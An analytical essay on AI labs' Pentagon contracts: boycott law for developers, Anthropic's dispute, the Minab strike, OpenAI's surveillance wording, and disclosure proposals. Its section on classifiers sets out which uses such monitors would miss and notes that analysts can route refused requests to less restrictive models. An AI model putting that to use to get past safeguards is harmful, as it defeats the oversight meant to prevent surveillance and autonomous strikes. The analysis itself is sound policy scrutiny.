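In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to press local officials and businesses for desegregation and jobs. Some merchants sued, and the state's courts held the boycotters liable for more than $1 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), all eight US Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse that judgment. The Court held that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott aimed at political change, including speeches, pickets and publicly naming people who kept shopping at the stores. Only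 people responsible for violence could be held liable for the damage it caused.

The protection has limits. In 1990 the same court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would help their clients too, but the justices treated the boycott as ordinary price-fixing because the lawyers were competitors seeking more money for themselves.

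Developers who refuse to buy from a lab until it drops an "any lawful use" clause are much closer to the Mississippi boycotters. An even closer match is a 1980 appeals court case, in which Missouri sued the National Organization for Women under antitrust law for persuading groups to hold their conventions outside states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. The court refused to apply that law to a political campaign. The table is a rough guide to the risks, but a company with a lot at stake should ask a lawyer.

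| What developers do | Likely legal position in the US |
|---|---|
| One company stops buying and explains why | Lawful, if it honours its existing contract |
| Programmers and campaigners urge others to leave | Protected speech, if what they say is true |
| Individuals and unrelated firms pledge to leave until a policy changes | Probably protected under *Claiborne* |
| Competing companies agree not to buy from a lab | Uncertain; a regulator or the lab could allege an illegal group boycott |
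| Competing companies also demand lower prices | Probably illegal |

Competing companies that want to respond to a lab's policy can reduce the risk by not discussing prices and by each deciding for itself whether to leave. The conditional pledge described earlier, which takes effect once enough developers have signed, is safest when most signatories are individuals or firms in different markets.

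A recent lawsuit over an advertiser boycott shows that a weak legal case can still do damage. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging that they had conspired to withhold advertising. Within days, the federation closed the small initiative at the centre of the case, saying that the litigation had drained its resources. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in March 2026, about a year and a half after the initiative closed.

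The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used antitrust law against boycotts. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in 2025, the FTC made Omnicom promise not to join agreements that steer advertising away from publishers over their political views. The FTC also demanded records from Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertisements running beside extremist posts on X, but a federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation. An AI boycott run by an industry body could face similar action. A loose campaign of individual programmers would be harder to target because it has no membership list to subpoena and little money to win in a lawsuit.

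### State laws against boycotts

More than 30 states restrict public contracts with companies that boycott Israel. In Arkansas, a newspaper refused to sign the required pledge not to boycott Israel and lost advertising from a state college. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the law, reasoning that *Claiborne* protects what boycotters say but that a decision not to buy something is not speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so whether the First Amendment protects a refusal to buy remains unsettled in much of the country.

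Texas and several other states have passed similar laws to protect fossil fuel and gun companies. None of these laws appears to cover AI labs or military suppliers in general, but a state could easily pass one that does. Depending on how the state defines a boycott, a company with a state contract might already be breaking its promise not to boycott Israel if it dropped Google or Amazon over Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. Most developers don't sell to state governments and can ignore these laws.

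### Protection against retaliation

US courts already give companies some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cited, the Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships. Earlier rulings protect government contractors from losing their work because of their opinions. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic's complaint, which is very fast for a court, but contractors had already begun looking for alternatives. A smaller lab might not be able to afford such a case.

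Some members of Congress have proposed clearer rules. In March 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, put forward an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would stop the government from retaliating against technology companies that restrict dangerous uses of their products. The AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. Under Slotkin's bill, labs would have less need to insist on those limits themselves, and the Pentagon would have less reason to punish them for doing so. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

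## Can customers check a lab's limits, and do the limits change what governments do?

Neither of those proposals is law, so for now the limits on military AI are whatever each lab can negotiate and enforce. A developer who spends three months rebuilding an agent to reward a lab for its limits is assuming that the military will keep to them, and often the lab itself can't tell whether the military does.

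### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. He said he didn't know, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models, but he maintained that the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web found the two statements hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether that use followed the rules (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

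Amodei's position is a little more defensible than that. If Maven, the Palantir system that ran Claude, requires a person to approve every strike, he could know that the rule held without knowing what Claude contributed. But he would be relying on Palantir's or the Pentagon's description of Maven, because Anthropic saw nothing firsthand.

Anthropic supplied Claude to Palantir, Palantir built it into Maven under its own $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, and US Central Command ran Maven on classified networks. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that when a lab supplies a model through a contractor, a separate commercial agreement between the two may govern how soldiers use it, whatever the lab has agreed with the Pentagon. The public has not seen the full text of any of these agreements.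 The records of what soldiers asked Claude are on networks that few outsiders are allowed to access, so developers have even less evidence than Anthropic of how the military uses Claude.

The Pentagon may hold it against a lab for asking how its model was used. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), the Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after US forces used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, which Anthropic denied. Officials said that arguing with a supplier over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable. Michael later cited what appears to be the same incident in court as a reason to distrust the company.

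Eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and the role of AI was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported by then that Maven recommended the school as a target. Amnesty International USA reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the inquiry. If senators have to restrict funds to get this information, a customer who asks a lab for it is unlikely to get an answer.

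Even complete records might not show whether Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was effective, because it requires only that a person be involved. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Each strike once took about four working hours to plan and now takes about 14 seconds. Sankar was praising his own company's product, and other officers may spend longer checking each target. But a person who approved a target every 14 seconds would still meet Anthropic's requirement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that targeting could speed up until human decisions were little more than a "rubber stamp" (Manson and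 Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

### How lawyers read OpenAI's wording

OpenAI has published more of its Pentagon contract than the other labs, so its wording is the easiest to examine. The March revision bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance. Lawyers at EFF, a digital rights group, object that the government has for years called its mass collection of Americans' messages incidental to spying on foreigners, and therefore not intentional.

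Suppose the military intercepts a foreign official's messages and collects those of 10,000 Americans in the process. If an analyst asks the model to summarise the whole file, the model reads the Americans' messages, but the Pentagon could argue that the purpose was foreign intelligence. Tillipman thinks that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products like these. A former Pentagon official quoted by The Intercept (2026) called the word a "get out of jail free card".

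If the contract does exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, that would remove much of this problem. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he doesn't believe it does. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he has an interest here, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

The more favourable reading of the revised terms rests on their explicit mention of purchased data. An agency that buys a file of Americans' phone locations and searches it for particular people can hardly call the search accidental. This is probably why Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher quoted earlier, thought the new wording was a significant improvement.

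Tillipman also sees some value in clauses that merely repeat the law. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she explains that OpenAI generally couldn't go to court over an illegal search of someone else's data, but could treat the search as a breach of its own contract.

The references to existing law are harder to defend. OpenAI says that its contract ties the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if the government later loosens them, and OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan confirmed that this was the intention. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording doesn't achieve this, because courts normally read "applicable law" as the law in force when somebody acts. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators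 had promised banks favourable accounting if they took over failing rivals, and Congress then abolished it. The Supreme Court did not read the banks' contractual duty to obey applicable law as freezing the rules, though the government could owe damages for changing them.

*Winstar* concerns what Congress may change, and it does not stop the Pentagon from agreeing to stricter limits on a product's use than the law imposes. Howard and Versweyveld's stronger point is that lawyers who want a contract to apply the law as it stood on a certain date write an explicit "freezing clause", and the published excerpts contain none. Tillipman notes one hint in OpenAI's favour, a reference to the Pentagon's weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But that date appears in a sentence about testing weapons, while the sentence about human control is undated and applies only where "law, regulation, or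 Department policy" requires such control. Bullock objects that the department can change its own policy whenever it wants.

### What a lab can block, and what it can only walk away from

Even if the limits were better worded, a lab would still have to notice when a customer broke them. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can do more to detect this than one that hands over a copy. OpenAI says its Pentagon models run only in the cloud, so it can keep updating its classifiers, programs that check how people use the model and can flag or block a request. Anthropic could not access or change Claude once the military had installed it, so it had to rely on Claude's training and on its contracts.

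The table gives rough judgements of what such software could catch under OpenAI's arrangement.

| Limit | Classifiers might catch | Classifiers would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Thousands of requests to profile named people | Profiles of people whom the file lists only by number |
| Tracking with bought data | A request that names the data broker | The origin of an unlabelled file of phone locations |
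| Autonomous weapons | A request to choose a target | Whether anybody reviewed the answer before firing |
| Intelligence agencies | An account that belongs to one | A military unit that passes results to one |

Running the model only in the cloud keeps it out of a missile or a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model on a distant server could still send targets to a drone with a working link, so OpenAI depends on its classifiers and its contract to prevent that too.

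The Pentagon may also be able to overrule the classifiers. Tillipman considers them potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, but asks which term would take precedence if they block a use that "all lawful purposes" allows. OpenAI says it keeps full control but has not published the relevant clause. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models without constraints on lawful military use, which suggests the government may not accept that control. Google has already agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

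If the software misses a breach or the Pentagon overrides it, the lab can only end the contract, and by then the surveillance or strike would already have happened. Under the usual federal rules, a contractor has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation afterwards. The July 2025 awards were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules, so a lab's right to leave depends on terms the public can't read. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but it has not said which kind of agreement it signed.

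A lab may not be free to withdraw its model in wartime either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### What replaced Claude

Before the dispute, Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified systems. Sankar said that by October the Pentagon had replaced it with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. He said the change had no operational impact.

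According to Tech Times, the department began comparing Anthropic's rivals three days after it declared the company a risk, starting with 25 heavy users. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the removal deadline slipped from late August into September, which fits the roughly seven months the whole switch took.

The replacements generally came with weaker limits. OpenAI's terms are looser than Anthropic's on autonomous weapons, and Google's are looser on both autonomous weapons and surveillance. xAI appears to have published no limits of its own for classified work, and the Pentagon can run Nemotron itself, without NVIDIA seeing any of the requests.

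Sankar also said that users who build applications choose which model to use. If OpenAI's classifiers block a request, an analyst may be able to send it to Grok or Nemotron, so what the military can do depends largely on the least restrictive model available. If each of four models independently had a 50% chance of refusing a use, all four would refuse it about 6% of the time.

Michael wants the Pentagon to be able to move work between AI providers. He told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses several providers, so one lab's threat to leave puts much less pressure on it than it would have in February.

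The government could also bypass the labs. The reporter Sam Biddle argued in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that agencies can now buy the kind of surveillance abilities people used to associate with the NSA, sometimes from obscure contractors. A contractor that ran an open-weight model on purchased data would need nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Did the refusal achieve anything?

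Anthropic's refusal did not slow the war in Iran. The military kept using Claude in Maven and struck 13,000 targets by 6 April, about 340 a day. Anthropic hadn't tried to prevent this, since it objected only to two uses. The Pentagon needed a more permissive model on its classified networks for those uses, and Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cleared xAI's that same week. Connecting a new model to systems like Maven took months, so the refusal may have delayed a prohibited use by that long. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon had planned such a use.

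The loss of quality also seems to have been temporary. In February an official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026) that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. There is no public evidence of lasting harm to the military's work. A worse model would not clearly reduce civilian deaths, because it might recommend the wrong targets more often.

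OpenAI's clause on bought data resembles what the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic, and Anthropic's public stand probably made it harder for OpenAI to settle for less. Eight weeks later, though, Google accepted looser wording. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, told Nolan that the other labs could have "closed ranks" with Anthropic and had instead let the administration play them off against one another. Michael said the whole industry agreed to serve the department in the same way "except for one", according to MeriTalk. A lab considering refusal today has seen the government punish Anthropic and rivals take its place, which probably discourages refusal more than Anthropic's courage encourages it.

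Legislation is the most promising reply, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it ran itself. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions like domestic surveillance. Anthropic's refusal showed the public that some mass surveillance is lawful, but this will limit the government only if Congress passes a law.

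### The case for staying

Altman defended working with the Pentagon, even on imperfect terms, to his staff. He predicted that at least one other lab, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If so, a less careful lab will take over the work whenever a careful one leaves. By staying, OpenAI can at least watch how the military uses its models and raise objections.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a lab can see from the inside. Anthropic was inside during the Minab strike and learned nothing about its model's role. OpenAI's arrangement should give it a better view, if it works as the company describes. Anthropic also hadn't chosen to leave, so its realistic alternative to refusing was to sign the "any lawful use" terms and hope to influence the Pentagon informally, which outsiders couldn't have checked.

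The argument is strongest for work that a careful supplier would do better. If the military is going to use AI to analyse targets anyway, a lab that cares about errors may build a model that makes fewer of them, which could save lives. The argument is much weaker for mass surveillance, because the surveillance is itself the harm and a more accurate model makes it worse. A lab that refuses this work gives up only the chance to make the surveillance more efficient.

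### What disclosure would help customers

A developer can reward only conduct it can observe. The following disclosures would help, roughly in order of difficulty:

- **Contract type and route.** The lab would name the kind of agreement it signed and the contractors through which the military reaches its model.
- **Full unclassified terms.** Definitions and dispute clauses matter as much as the headline limits, because they can weaken them.
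- **Outside legal review.** A lawyer with a security clearance would read the whole contract and report whether the published excerpts are accurate and whether anything else in it undercuts them.
- **Yearly counts.** The lab would publish how many requests its classifiers blocked, how often the government asked it to loosen a filter, and how often it agreed.
- **An independent audit.** Cleared auditors would check a sample of real use against the limits. This would need the Pentagon's consent.

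No lab appears to have offered outside review or an audit of its military work. OpenAI has come closest to useful disclosure by publishing contract excerpts and its July principles, but it still judges its own compliance. Nolan reported in March that some OpenAI employees and independent analysts wanted outside lawyers to read the full contract and advise concerned staff. OpenAI doesn't appear to have agreed. The Pentagon planned a working group on AI and privacy, but the members it announced were the labs, cloud companies and its own officials.

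Anthropic has published its two limits, and in 2024 it published its exceptions for intelligence work. But much of what the public knows about its dealings with the Pentagon comes from its lawsuits. Google has published no comparable excerpts of its classified contract.

Legal review is probably the best thing for developers to demand first. The lawyer's report could be a page long, contain no secrets, and cost the lab very little. The lab would still need the Pentagon's permission to show the lawyer any classified terms, but it could request it publicly and publish the answer.
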